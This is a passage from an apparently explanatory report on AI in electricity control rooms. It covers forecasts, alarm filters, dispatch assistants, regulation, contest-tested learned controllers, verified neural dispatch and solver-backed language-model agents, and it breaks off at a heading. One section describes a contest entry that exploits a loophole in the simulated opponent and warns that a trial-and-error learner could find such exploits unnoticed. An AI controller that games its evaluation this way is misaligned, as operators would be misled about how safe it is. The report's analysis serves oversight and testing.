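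The checks continue after approval. At least every five years, a planning organisation must study whether the scheme still works on the changed grid and whether it interferes with other schemes. The scheme's owner must test it every six years, or every twelve if its failure could have only a limited impact. After the scheme acts, or fails to act when it should have, the owner normally has 120 days to help analyze what happened. If the analysis reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to help prepare a plan to correct it.

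Engineers can review each case before the device goes into service because its logic is fixed and responds to a short list of events. The scheme needs a new review if the owner later adds an event or changes the response, but not if the owner changes only a threshold, for example from 500 to 450 MW.

Corrections of existing errors in the logic are also exempt. This lets owners fix a dangerous fault quickly, but a correction can introduce a new error. Owners could reduce this risk by comparing the old and new versions and asking the coordinator to review any unintended differences. The same kind of comparison would have exposed AEMO's faulty update.

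## What AI is used for in control rooms today

Engineers can check a remedial action scheme case by case, but not a neural network or a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data. By late 2026 several grid companies had such models in their control rooms, nearly always with a person or a conventional program between the model's output and the equipment. The harm a wrong output can do depends mostly on that arrangement. (The software that sends out instructions automatically in Australia is not AI in this sense, because engineers wrote its equations and limits.)

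### Forecasts

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, describes two working tools in its August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. One forecasts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible customers. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead.

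Suppose batteries are forecast to hold 1,000 MWh at 7 p.m., and staff count on them for 500 MW over two hours. If they hold only 600 MWh, they will run out after 72 minutes. Staff would see the shortfall coming, but perhaps too late to start a power station that needs several hours' notice.

ERCOT averages the forecasts of seven models, which helps only as far as their errors differ. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has standard deviation

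σ √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/7 )

Averaging the models' outputs would cut the typical error by 62 per cent if their errors were independent, but by only 9 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for models trained on the same history. ERCOT uses an additional neural network for some extreme weather, when historical data is probably least helpful.

ERCOT's staff read these forecasts on a screen. A forecast that goes straight into the dispatch software can do more damage, because it changes instructions without a human decision. In 2019, PJM's neural-network demand forecast went directly into its dispatch program, although a dispatcher could correct it with a bias. In Australia in August 2025, faulty forecasts from an outside company set the targets of many wind and solar farms to zero.

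Bad inputs to ERCOT's dispatch software cause most of its pricing anomalies, and ERCOT is also developing an AI tool to find them. Its current rule-based check is slow, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. This is a promising use of AI because a false alarm takes up some staff time, and a missed error leaves ERCOT no worse off than it is now, as long as it keeps the old check.

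### Documents and alarms

PJM uses HyperQ, a tool it deployed with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from companies that want to connect new power stations. The tool checks, for example, whether an applicant has shown that it controls the site. Khan (2026) says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the tool identifies possible deficiencies and frees staff for other work. A mistake in this review might delay a project, but it can't immediately overload a line.

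Alarm filtering has higher stakes than the clerical work it resembles. The Shenzhen branch of China Southern Power Grid has used a model called Tianxuan-Lingxi for a year, according to Science and Technology Daily's *First Megacity Grid Dispatch Model Completes a Year in Shenzhen* (2026). The city's distribution control room receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. The model removes invalid and minor alarms, cutting the number a dispatcher has to watch from an average of 750 a day to fewer than 50.

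In 2003, FirstEnergy's dispatchers received no alarms and concluded that the grid was fine. A filter that wrongly removes an alarm has the same effect on a smaller scale. If one in every thousand removed alarms matters, a filter that removes 700 a day will hide about five important ones a week. The Shenzhen company reports how many alarms the model removes but not how many of those were important.

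A grid operator could estimate the share of removed alarms that are important by having people review a random sample. If they check n removed alarms and find no important ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 alarms with no important ones among them, or a little over four days' worth for one dispatcher.

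The same model reviews operation tickets, the written sequences of switching steps that field crews and dispatchers follow. A dispatcher used to take about 30 minutes to review one, and the model takes under 20 seconds. This is a clear gain if the model's review is added to the dispatcher's, but if it replaces the dispatcher's, a missed error could lead someone to connect a line while a crew is working on it.

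### Plans that a dispatcher confirms

Chinese grid companies have gone furthest in letting AI propose actions, though the names they give these systems overstate their authority. State Grid calls its Jiaxing system a "virtual chief dispatcher", but China Daily (2025) describes it as a decision aid for the distribution network. It detects anomalies, drafts tickets, makes telephone calls and assigns repair work. In a pilot in one city, it cut the time dispatchers spent looking for information by 30 per cent.

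State Grid's AI system in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, has been in trial operation since February 2026. In *Xiong'an Has a "Smart Power Steward"*, Li (2026) describes watching it handle a simulated fault in which several lines were damaged at once. The system produced several plans for supplying the affected customers by other routes and ranked them by the number of switches to operate, the loading of the remaining lines, the risk to the grid and whether the protection settings would still be suitable. A dispatcher told Li that people could take hours to work through such a fault and that the system delivers a plan within a minute.

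Every dispatch instruction in Xiong'an must pass a safety check and get a person's confirmation, and the system logs each step. The system combines a large model with smaller models of the grid's physics, and safety rules set hard limits on what it may plan. The design is sensible because the safety check doesn't depend on the large model being right. But if the check uses the same grid data as the plan, an error in a line's recorded status will affect both.

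The company says the system has handled more than 20 abnormal events and found 22 weak points in the grid. The company doesn't say how many plans dispatchers rejected, which would be a more informative figure.

In Hangzhou, the dispatcher on shift types a problem, such as a substation close to overload, into an AI system, which proposes a plan for rearranging the network. *An AI Dispatcher Arrives in Hangzhou* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) quotes the shift leader as saying that dispatchers base their instructions on these plans and save at least half an hour each time. State Grid's Hangzhou company claims that dispatch has become more than three times as efficient and that supply capacity has risen by 18.2 per cent. Both figures are hard to interpret without definitions and a comparison with a similar summer.

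### Closest to acting alone

The clearest candidate for AI that acts without a dispatcher is again in Shenzhen. The city's 10-kilovolt network has a "self-healing" function that restores power after a fault, and the model became part of it in 2026. Successful restorations take 1.5 minutes on average, at least 95 per cent less than by hand, which implies that manual restoration took half an hour or more. Dispatchers could hardly review each step in 1.5 minutes. But other utilities have long automated this kind of switching with fixed rules, and Science and Technology Daily does not explain which decisions the model makes.

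The model's demand forecasts also trigger requests to virtual power plants, which are groups of car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that one company controls together. When the forecast shows an overload, the city's management centre immediately tells these companies what kind of response it needs and how much. The companies decide which devices to adjust. The newspaper's account does not mention a dispatcher confirming the request.

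A wrong action in either case could cut off a neighbourhood or turn down air conditioners unnecessarily. It would be very unlikely to start a cascade across a region, because these are local networks and small loads. They are therefore a reasonable place to try automatic action, though success there would be weak evidence that redispatching large power stations automatically is safe.

### What American operators have ruled out

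No American system operator has announced anything comparable for transmission. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2026 that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion is "more important than ever". Khan lists many other possible uses, including outage planning, operator training and checking how well generators follow dispatch, but names only HyperQ as already in use.

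NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations also treats AI as support for dispatchers, who remain responsible for the decisions. This fits NERC's rule that a certified person must hold each real-time position.

ERCOT is more enthusiastic about what AI could do. In a white paper, it suggests that language models could recommend actions in emergencies, including cutting power to customers. It also warns that these models lack safety guardrails, are not adapted to physical principles and give probabilistic answers, which limits their reliability in critical applications. It considers them promising as "supportive tools" under expert oversight.

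ERCOT also proposes using AI to speed up the optimisation that includes contingencies, which is so slow that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies. It does not say whether a learned model would suggest solutions for conventional software to check or decide which contingencies to leave out. The second use is riskier because a mistake could hide the contingency that matters, whereas a bad suggestion that is then checked wastes only a few seconds. ERCOT also suggests using AI to locate the source of oscillations, which Spanish dispatchers had only minutes to do before the 2025 blackout.

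### eGridGPT and the Genesis Mission

The best-known American design for a control-room assistant is eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory). *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a language model connected to a digital twin, a software copy of the grid that can simulate an action without affecting the real equipment. The paper calls for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before operators rely on it.

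*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) describes how a related alarm tool would work. A dispatcher who sees a burst of alarms asks the tool to check them and run simulations. The language model chooses which programs to run, collects their results and finds the relevant emergency procedure. It then presents recommendations to the dispatcher as yes-or-no questions.

In Kroposki's example, the dispatcher must decide whether to restart a failed data link, rerun the power flow calculation, and redispatch generators through the automatic control system. Mistakenly approving the calculation does almost no harm, but mistakenly approving redispatch changes the output of real power stations, possibly when the data link has failed and measurements are missing. Approving redispatch should therefore take more than a single keystroke. The tool should at least show the dispatcher the simulated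 flows after each contingency and how old the measurements are.

Both documents describe a design, and neither reports an error rate or a trial on a working grid. Kroposki lists fully automated coordination between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step, and includes automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of future control rooms. Dispatchers most need help during emergencies, but that is also when the grid least resembles the training data.

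The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, is funding more work of this kind. It made its first selections in July 2026 (US Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026) and added 18 projects in October, bringing the first-year total to 297 (US Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The projects cover many sciences. Those on the grid include tools for operations, for studying new connections and for supporting operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

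Arizona State University will lead the development of a tool that generates scenarios for grid planning, according to *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a separate $14.2 million project on grid management with the Long Island Power Authority and others, according to *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation* (Harrington, 2026). These announcements describe plans, and it will probably be a year or more before any of the projects has results from a control room.

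### A laboratory test with one participant

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of an AI assistant for contingency analysis, conducted with one participant in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The assistant, called ACAT, used a neural network and a search procedure to recommend ways of removing simulated violations. The participant, an expert in contingency analysis, solved seven problems with and without ACAT on a standard test grid with 118 nodes.

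The table compares the first attempt without ACAT to the attempt with it. The action score measures how much the participant changed the grid, so lower is better.

| Problem | Seconds without | Seconds with | Action score without | Action score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloads after a line loss (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
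| Overload after a transformer loss (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, line loss (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse, transformer loss (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The zero is for a problem that the participant had seen twice before and solved from memory. The participant was slower with ACAT on four problems, but on three of them the participant worked with ACAT first and then repeated the problem without it, so practice may explain much of the difference. The study therefore can't show whether such a tool saves time.

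ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often, although the participant solved every problem without doing so. It identified places by node number, but dispatchers know substations by name. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle generators. The participant trusted the written procedures more than ACAT on most problems, even on the transformer overload, where the solution with ACAT needed only half as much change to the grid.

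A simple calculation shows when an assistant is worth consulting. Let T be the time a dispatcher needs to solve a problem alone, c the time it takes to read and check a recommendation, and a the share of recommendations that turn out to be usable. If the dispatcher starts afresh after a bad one, the average time with the assistant is c + (1 − a)T, so it saves time only when

c < aT

If a dispatcher needs ten minutes to solve a problem unaided and 60 per cent of recommendations are usable, checking each one has to take less than six minutes to save time on average. Clear reasons, familiar names and an automatic contingency check would shorten the checking, but faster computation would not. The calculation also assumes that the dispatcher spots every bad recommendation. A dispatcher who doesn't will save time but execute some bad ones.

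### Law and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. From 2 December 2027, these systems will have to keep logs, meet accuracy requirements and let a person oversee and stop them. The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026.

The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A model that blocks dispatch instructions likely to overload a line probably fits this description, while a demand forecast probably doesn't. A model that proposes the instructions is harder to classify, even though its mistakes could be just as dangerous.

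In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding guidance on using AI with the computers that run industrial equipment. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They also prefer that operators send data out to an AI system instead of giving it standing access to the control network.

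In North America, NERC's security standards have a more immediate effect because they restrict cloud computing. Kroposki says they currently allow no cloud services in control rooms, so eGridGPT has to run on the operator's own machines. ERCOT thinks NERC may need to revise its definitions. For now, control rooms can't simply connect to the strongest commercial models, most of which run in their developers' data centres.

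### Speed and caution

The case for adopting AI faster is that dispatchers have more work and no more time to do it. China's southern grid had about 87,000 MW of small-scale solar in September 2026, and its regional market has 290,000 participants, according to Economic Information Daily's *How Is Electricity Dispatched?* (2026). Companies often can't see what these small plants are producing or confirm that they have followed an instruction. Kroposki mentions alarms arriving at 1,000 an hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each, too little for anyone to give them proper attention. An alarm filter that makes some mistakes may therefore still be safer than a tired dispatcher who makes more.

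That argument is strong for using AI to sort alarms and draft plans, but weaker for removing the dispatcher's confirmation, because dispatchers who spend less time gathering information have more time to check instructions. The argument also depends on whether small devices need central instructions. In southern China, market results increasingly determine what these devices do, which leaves fewer decisions for the control room.

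Auditing is the most practical obstacle. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. After an ordinary dispatch error, investigators can rerun the software on the saved inputs, as AEMO did in 2022. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so the operator has to save the original output, the model version and the results of every program the model called. Asking the model afterwards for its reasons does not replace these records, because its explanation may be plausible but wrong about how it reached the answer.

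ERCOT says that people must also tune AI models continuously as the grid evolves, whereas a coordinator has four months to review a remedial action scheme. Comparing old and new versions would have exposed AEMO's faulty update, but the comparison is harder with these models because retraining is meant to change some answers. The operator would have to decide beforehand which differences are unacceptable, such as a new plan that fails the N-1 test where the old one passed.

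Loss of skill is harder to measure. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. The warning starts from concern about over-reliance in financial markets, so the evidence for control rooms is indirect. It is still plausible, because a dispatcher who approves plans all year gets little practice in making them and will need that skill when the assistant fails. Operators could test for this by having dispatchers work some simulator shifts without the assistant each year and comparing the results over time.

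*"AI Dispatchers" Arrive for the Summer Peak* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) reports that Chinese industry sources expect AI to assist and people to decide for a long time. *New Study Proposes a Grid Dispatch Framework for Language-Model Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a research framework from the South China University of Technology that would widen AI's authority in stages, starting with low-risk tasks. Each stage would need its own evidence, because a model that sorts alarms well may still propose bad switching plans. Xiong'an's logs could supply some of that evidence if the company ran contingency analysis on both the plans its dispatchers used and those they rejected.

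## Learned controllers tested on simulated grids

A person confirms every dispatch instruction from the system in Xiong'an, so researchers can't tell from its record there how it would perform alone. On a simulated grid, they can let a trained program, or learned controller, act without approval and count how often the grid fails. They have mostly tested programs that learn by trial and error to reroute power, and neural networks that imitate the dispatch optimisation. Both can do well on average, but the strongest results rely on conventional software that simulates, repairs or replaces the controller's output before it takes effect.

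### The power network contests

In 2019 the French system operator RTE started a series of contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network". Most leading entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn more reward. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which drew more than 300 participants. Each run simulated one week in five-minute steps on a test grid of up to 118 nodes.

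At every step the controller saw all flows, outputs and demands, and could act or do nothing. It had more than 70,000 cheap actions that changed the grid's layout and so sent power along different routes. It could switch a line, or split a substation so that its lines and generators connected to two separate nodes. It could also change generators' output, at a higher cost. Planned maintenance took lines out of service, and on one of the two tracks a programmed opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times.

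A line tripped if it stayed overloaded too long. In the 2022 version of the simulator, the limit was three steps in a row, or 15 minutes, according to *HUGO* (2024). A run ended as soon as any customer lost supply.

Each week scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that never acts, and 80 for reaching the end. Entries could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but none did. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59 over 24 test weeks against the opponent and 51 on the track that varied the share of renewable power. In nine of the 24 weeks on the opponent track, none of the leading entries reached the end.

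### Simulating an action before taking it

All ten leading teams on each track simulated candidate actions before choosing one. A typical entry followed a written rule to do nothing unless a line was close to its limit. When one was, a neural network picked promising actions from a shortlist of at most 1,000, the simulator calculated the flows each would produce, and the program chose the best. Further rules reconnected lines when the contest allowed it. Simulating actions this way would rule out one that immediately overloaded a line, but not one that left the grid vulnerable to the next outage.

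It is unclear how much the learned part contributed. On the renewables track, a program with no learned part, which simulated a fixed list of 200 actions, came second with 49 points to the winner's 51. A similar program came fifth against the opponent, with 41 points to the winner's 59. Learning therefore seems to have helped more when lines failed unexpectedly, although Baidu's team also had far more experience and computing power than most.

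Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that a "greedy" program, which picks the action with the best simulated result, consistently kept a 14-node grid safer than a basic learned controller did. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes a controller that combines learning with a search through sequences of actions. On average, it kept the grid running for 98.4 per cent of a four-week test, against 91.8 per cent for the best controller without search and 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. In a separate comparison, the search completed almost as many of the 8,064 steps without guidance from a neural network (7,220) as with it (7,250).

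Success on 14 nodes is also a poor predictor of success on larger grids. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a standard learning method kept the 14-node grid running for 74 per cent of the time but a 118-node grid for only 7 per cent. Adding written rules raised these figures to 99 and 18 per cent.

### A strong entry with no learned rule

The AI4RealNet contest of 2026 used a grid with 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators. In each of three regions, an opponent disconnected a line about every 32 hours, usually for around two hours. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that ranked among the top five and finished 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. By comparison, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) reported that the best controllers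 of that time failed more than 30 per cent of contest scenarios, though the rules have changed since.

This entry chooses actions by simulation, without a learned decision rule. It collects candidate actions from a library of substation layouts, from distribution factors and from a small dispatch optimisation. It then simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead with the full power flow equations and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable power and redispatch. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each.

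The simulation is essential. One of the controller's optimisation programs completed only 70 of 764 practice weeks when it acted alone, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. The same program raised the number of completed weeks from 631 to 706 when it was part of the full controller, where its proposals had to pass a simulation first.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, and one that ranked actions only matched the handwritten ranking. A network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They caution that other models or training data might do better.

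Part of the entry's success comes from a loophole. The contest's opponent cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it can target there is already out, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loadings allow. Over the 764 practice weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, disconnecting three lines would not stop a storm from bringing down a fourth, and the grid would have less spare capacity when it did. Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed this trick deliberately and reported it. A program that learns by trial and error could find a similar loophole without its developers noticing, so a contest score is weak evidence of safety unless someone examines how the controller earned it.

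### Networks that imitate the dispatch optimisation

A neural network can also learn to predict the result of the dispatch optimisation. Given the demand at each node, it returns a power output for every generator in one pass, without searching for the optimum. The main advantage is speed. In *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*, Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023) estimate that a real-time risk study would need hundreds of thousands of dispatch solutions within seconds.

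A trained network's raw output is usually not a valid dispatch. Training makes the errors small but does not force them to cancel, so a thousand slightly wrong outputs rarely add up to exactly the demand. A small error in the wrong direction can also overload a line, because the cheapest dispatch often loads a line up to its limit, as in the three-node grid. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a plain network never balanced supply and demand. Its typical imbalance on the largest grid was about 3 per unit, or 300 MW on the usual 100 MW base.

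They added a repair step that closes the imbalance. If the predicted outputs P̂ᵢ add up to less than the demand L, each generator moves the same fraction η of the way to its maximum:

P̃ᵢ = P̂ᵢ + η (Pᵢᵐᵃˣ − P̂ᵢ), where η = ( L − Σᵢ P̂ᵢ ) / ( Σᵢ Pᵢᵐᵃˣ − Σᵢ P̂ᵢ )

If the network's proposed outputs add up to more than demand, a repair step shrinks every output by the same percentage. The repaired outputs always match demand and stay within each generator's range, provided the generators have enough total capacity. A similar step secures the required reserve. Because the repair is a simple formula, the network can train with it and learn to propose outputs that are still low-cost after the repair.

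The table shows results without reserve requirements. The cost gap is the average excess over the cheapest dispatch, including penalties for imbalance and overloaded lines.

| Nodes | Cost gap, plain network | Cost gap, with repair | Network with repair, 256 cases | Conventional solver, one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,470 (French grid) | 41% | 1.30% | 6.5 ms | 364 ms |
| 9,241 | 44% | 0.32% | 7.0 ms | 914 ms |
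| 13,659 | 58% | 0.21% | 8.2 ms | 1,481 ms |
| 30,000 | 109% | 0.39% | 11.7 ms | 4,567 ms |

The network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a single ordinary processor core, so the comparison somewhat overstates the network's speed advantage. The gain for large batches is still very large. It hardly matters for issuing one instruction every five minutes, since the solver needs less than five seconds even on the largest grid. The case for these networks is therefore much stronger in risk studies, where an occasional poor answer does little harm, than in issuing instructions.

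The repair also does not enforce line limits, which the dispatch model allows to be exceeded at a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt. In the three-node grid, suppose the network predicts 121 MW at A and 27 MW at C for a demand of 150 MW, and the generators can produce at most 200 and 100 MW. The outputs are 2 MW short, so η = 2/152 and the repair raises them to about 122 and 28 MW. Supply now equals demand, but A is further above the 120 MW that the N-1 criterion allows. An engineer could cap A at 120 MW here, but on a large grid each generator affects many lines, so relieving one line can overload another. The model in these tests did not include limits on flows after a contingency.

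### Checking the cost of each answer

A learned model's dispatches can average within 1 per cent of the lowest possible cost even when a few are far more expensive. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) cites earlier work in which the worst gap exceeded 100 per cent. Its method checks each dispatch before using it. One neural network predicts the dispatch and a second predicts a set of prices, from which the software calculates a lower bound on the cost of any valid dispatch. If the predicted dispatch's cost is close enough to that bound, the software uses that dispatch. Otherwise a conventional solver takes over.

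Suppose a network proposes 115 MW at A and 35 MW at C in the three-node grid, at a cost of $5,200 an hour. The second network prices power at C at $49.50 and each megawatt of A's 120 MW limit at $19.50. The lower bound is

49.50 × 150 − 19.50 × 120 = $5,085

The proposal therefore costs at most 2.3 per cent more than the cheapest dispatch, and the software can calculate this limit without knowing that the true minimum is $5,100. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, it would call the solver even though the real gap is slightly under 2 per cent. Imprecise prices waste some time on unnecessary solver runs, but they never cause the software to accept a proposal whose extra cost exceeds the tolerance.

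Klamkin and colleagues solved a batch of 240,000 cases on a 9,241-node grid about 925 times as fast as a conventional solver running on 24 processors. Their solutions had a guaranteed cost gap of at most 1 per cent. The guarantee applies to the optimisation problem the software received, so a dispatch can pass the cost check and still be unsafe if that problem has the wrong lines in service or omits a contingency.

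Another option is to give the network's answer to the solver as a starting point. *GridSFM* (2026) reports that this cut the solver's iterations by a factor of about 7.5 on a 2,000-node model of Texas. That gain is much smaller, but the solver still checks every constraint in the final answer.

### Proving a worst case

Testing a network on 5,000 cases does not rule out a serious violation in the next one. Formal verification instead searches a whole range of inputs mathematically. For a range D of possible demands d, it calculates

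ν = max over d in D, and over every line k, of ( | fₖ(d) | − limitₖ )

where fₖ(d) is the flow on line k when the generators follow the network's output. If ν is zero or less, no demand in the range leads to an overload. If it is 5 MW, no overload is larger than that, and the calculation also finds the demand that causes it.

The search is possible because many neural networks consist of units that each output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. If the set of units that are on is fixed, the whole network is linear. The verification software adds a yes-or-no variable for each unit and solves the resulting mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) shows that the bound is exact if the solver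 reaches the global optimum.

The three-node grid needs only one such unit. Suppose training has produced this rule for the output at A, with C supplying the rest:

P_A = d − 0.95 × max(0, d − 119)

The correct rule would use 1 and 120 instead of 0.95 and 119. Over the demand range of 100 to 160 MW, the unit is off up to 119 MW and on above that. P_A is linear on each stretch, so its maximum is at 100, 119 or 160 MW, where it equals 100, 119 and 121.05 MW respectively. The worst violation of the 120 MW limit is therefore exactly 1.05 MW. Testing only demands up to 139 MW would have revealed no violation. Reducing A's output by 1.05 MW at every demand and raising C's by the same amount would make the rule safe over the whole range, for an extra $21 an hour.

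The proof doesn't cover a demand of 200 MW, at which A would produce 123 MW before that correction. It also assumes that all three lines are in service. If line A-B is already out, all of A's output flows over A-C, which has a normal rating of 100 MW. The proof remains mathematically correct, but the rule then overloads A-C at most demands in the verified range.

A neural network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns. Solvers can exclude most of them without checking each one, but exact verification has mostly been done on small grids. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) verified networks for grids of 39, 118 and 162 nodes. Penalising violations during training reduced the worst violation of generator limits by at least 25 per cent. But on the 162-node grid, the dispatch from one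 of the improved networks could cost up to 45 per cent more than the optimum.

Those proofs use the linear model, which leaves out voltage. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) extends verification to the full equations on grids of up to 300 nodes. Training against the worst case reduced the largest violations of generators' power limits by at least 55 per cent for one of the two neural network designs. For some neural networks trained without this step, the calculated bounds on generator output were too loose for verification to be practical. The fast neural networks in the previous table handle grids up to 100 times as large.

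### How the tests differ from a control room

In most of these tests, the controller receives the true state of the grid. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, changed the readings a learned controller received on a 14-node grid, but not the grid itself. When each step had a 20 per cent chance of introducing a new false reading, lasting half an hour on average, the controller lasted about 95 per cent as long as normal. When another program learned which readings to falsify and when, the controller lasted less than 30 per cent as long as normal.

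That second program could replace readings with zero or a huge number, which bad-data tests would often catch. It could also shift readings by up to 10 per cent, which Tjhay and colleagues say state estimation can miss. Random errors are closer to what control rooms ordinarily see, so the 95 per cent figure is more relevant to faulty meters. But the experiment did not include a wrong line status, which corrupts many calculated flows at once and was the problem that disabled MISO's estimator in 2003.

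Because of how the 2026 contest platform worked, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller kept using the original grid's distribution factors even after lines had opened. The controller still finished 189 weeks, probably because the later simulation started from the current layout and could reject bad candidates.

Most neural networks that imitate dispatch need retraining when the grid's layout changes, according to *GridSFM*, so outages absent from training are a problem for them. Newer designs take the layout as an input. *Loop-OPF* (2026) reports that its model had smaller errors than two competing designs on all four grids when tested on 14 line and generator outages that were not among the 44 used in training. The model received information about each outage and computed a separate dispatch for it. Meeting the N-1 criterion is harder because one dispatch has to suit every listed outage.

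*GENCO* (2026) measures how accuracy declines as outages accumulate. The network it tests calculates power flows, not dispatch, and was trained on a 2,000-node Texas grid with up to two pieces of equipment out of service. Its median error in power balance was 2.85 times smaller than the linear model's with one outage, but only 1.5 times smaller with 20. The gradual decline is encouraging, but the largest errors matter more for safety than the median.

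Learned controllers also struggle with unusual generation patterns. In the 2020 contest, at least one entry finished every test week in which renewables supplied 17 or 22 per cent of the power. All seven unfinished weeks on that track had renewable shares of 27 or 32 per cent, although the training data included shares of up to 30 per cent.

The contests also use a weaker definition of safety than control rooms do. A controller can supply all demand for a week even if, for most of that week, one more failure would have caused a blackout. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a controller that simulates its ten best actions with each line out in turn and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action fails this test, the controller chooses based on the flows with all lines in service. The test leaves out one line because losing it always starts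 a cascade within three steps. A system operator would have to change the dispatch or cut off customers to protect against that failure, or explain why it was not on the contingency list.

Even by the contest's own standard, 19 failures in 208 weeks is about one every 11 weeks. The opponent attacked far more often than lines fail on most real grids, so this rate does not predict real blackouts. Researchers would need about 1,560 simulated weeks without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails less than once in ten years. Computers can run that many, but the simulations would also have to include, at realistic rates, wrong line statuses, missing readings and outages outside the expected list.

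## Language-model agents that propose grid actions

Learned controllers usually choose from a fixed set of actions on one grid. A language-model agent is a large language model that calls software tools and proposes or takes actions. It can start from a question in ordinary words, such as "which line failure would cause the most trouble tonight?" Since 2025, researchers have built several such agents for grid work and tested them on simulated grids. The figures these agents report are usually right when a conventional solver computes them. It is less clear whether the actions they propose are safe, because most of the agents run fewer checks than a control room does.

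### Why a solver does the arithmetic

A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a program and its inputs, such as a request to run the power flow for the 118-node grid. Ordinary software reads this text, runs the program and adds the results to the model's input. The model then calls another tool or writes its answer.

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, July 2026) divides the work into three parts. The language model interprets the request, picks the tools and explains the results. A conventional solver computes every physical quantity. A separate check then compares the results with the grid's limits, and the figures in the answer with the solver's output. If the check fails, the agent has to report the failure instead of giving a number.

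Their tests show why the model shouldn't do the calculation itself. They randomly changed the loads and generator settings on standard test grids and had GPT-5.5 work out the flows with and without a solver:

| Nodes | Average error in line flow, model alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.1 MW | 0.003 MW |
| 30 | 6.4 MW | 0.002 MW |
| 57 | 40.6 MW | 0.002 MW |
| 118 | 98.8 MW | 0.003 MW |

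Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also made large errors on the bigger grids without a solver. Having to write out the whole solution without running code put the models at a slight disadvantage, but the comparison still leaves little doubt that an agent should calculate with software. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) similarly reports that a model answering from memory got the energy losses on a local network wrong, while an agent with a solver got them right.

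### One request through GridMind

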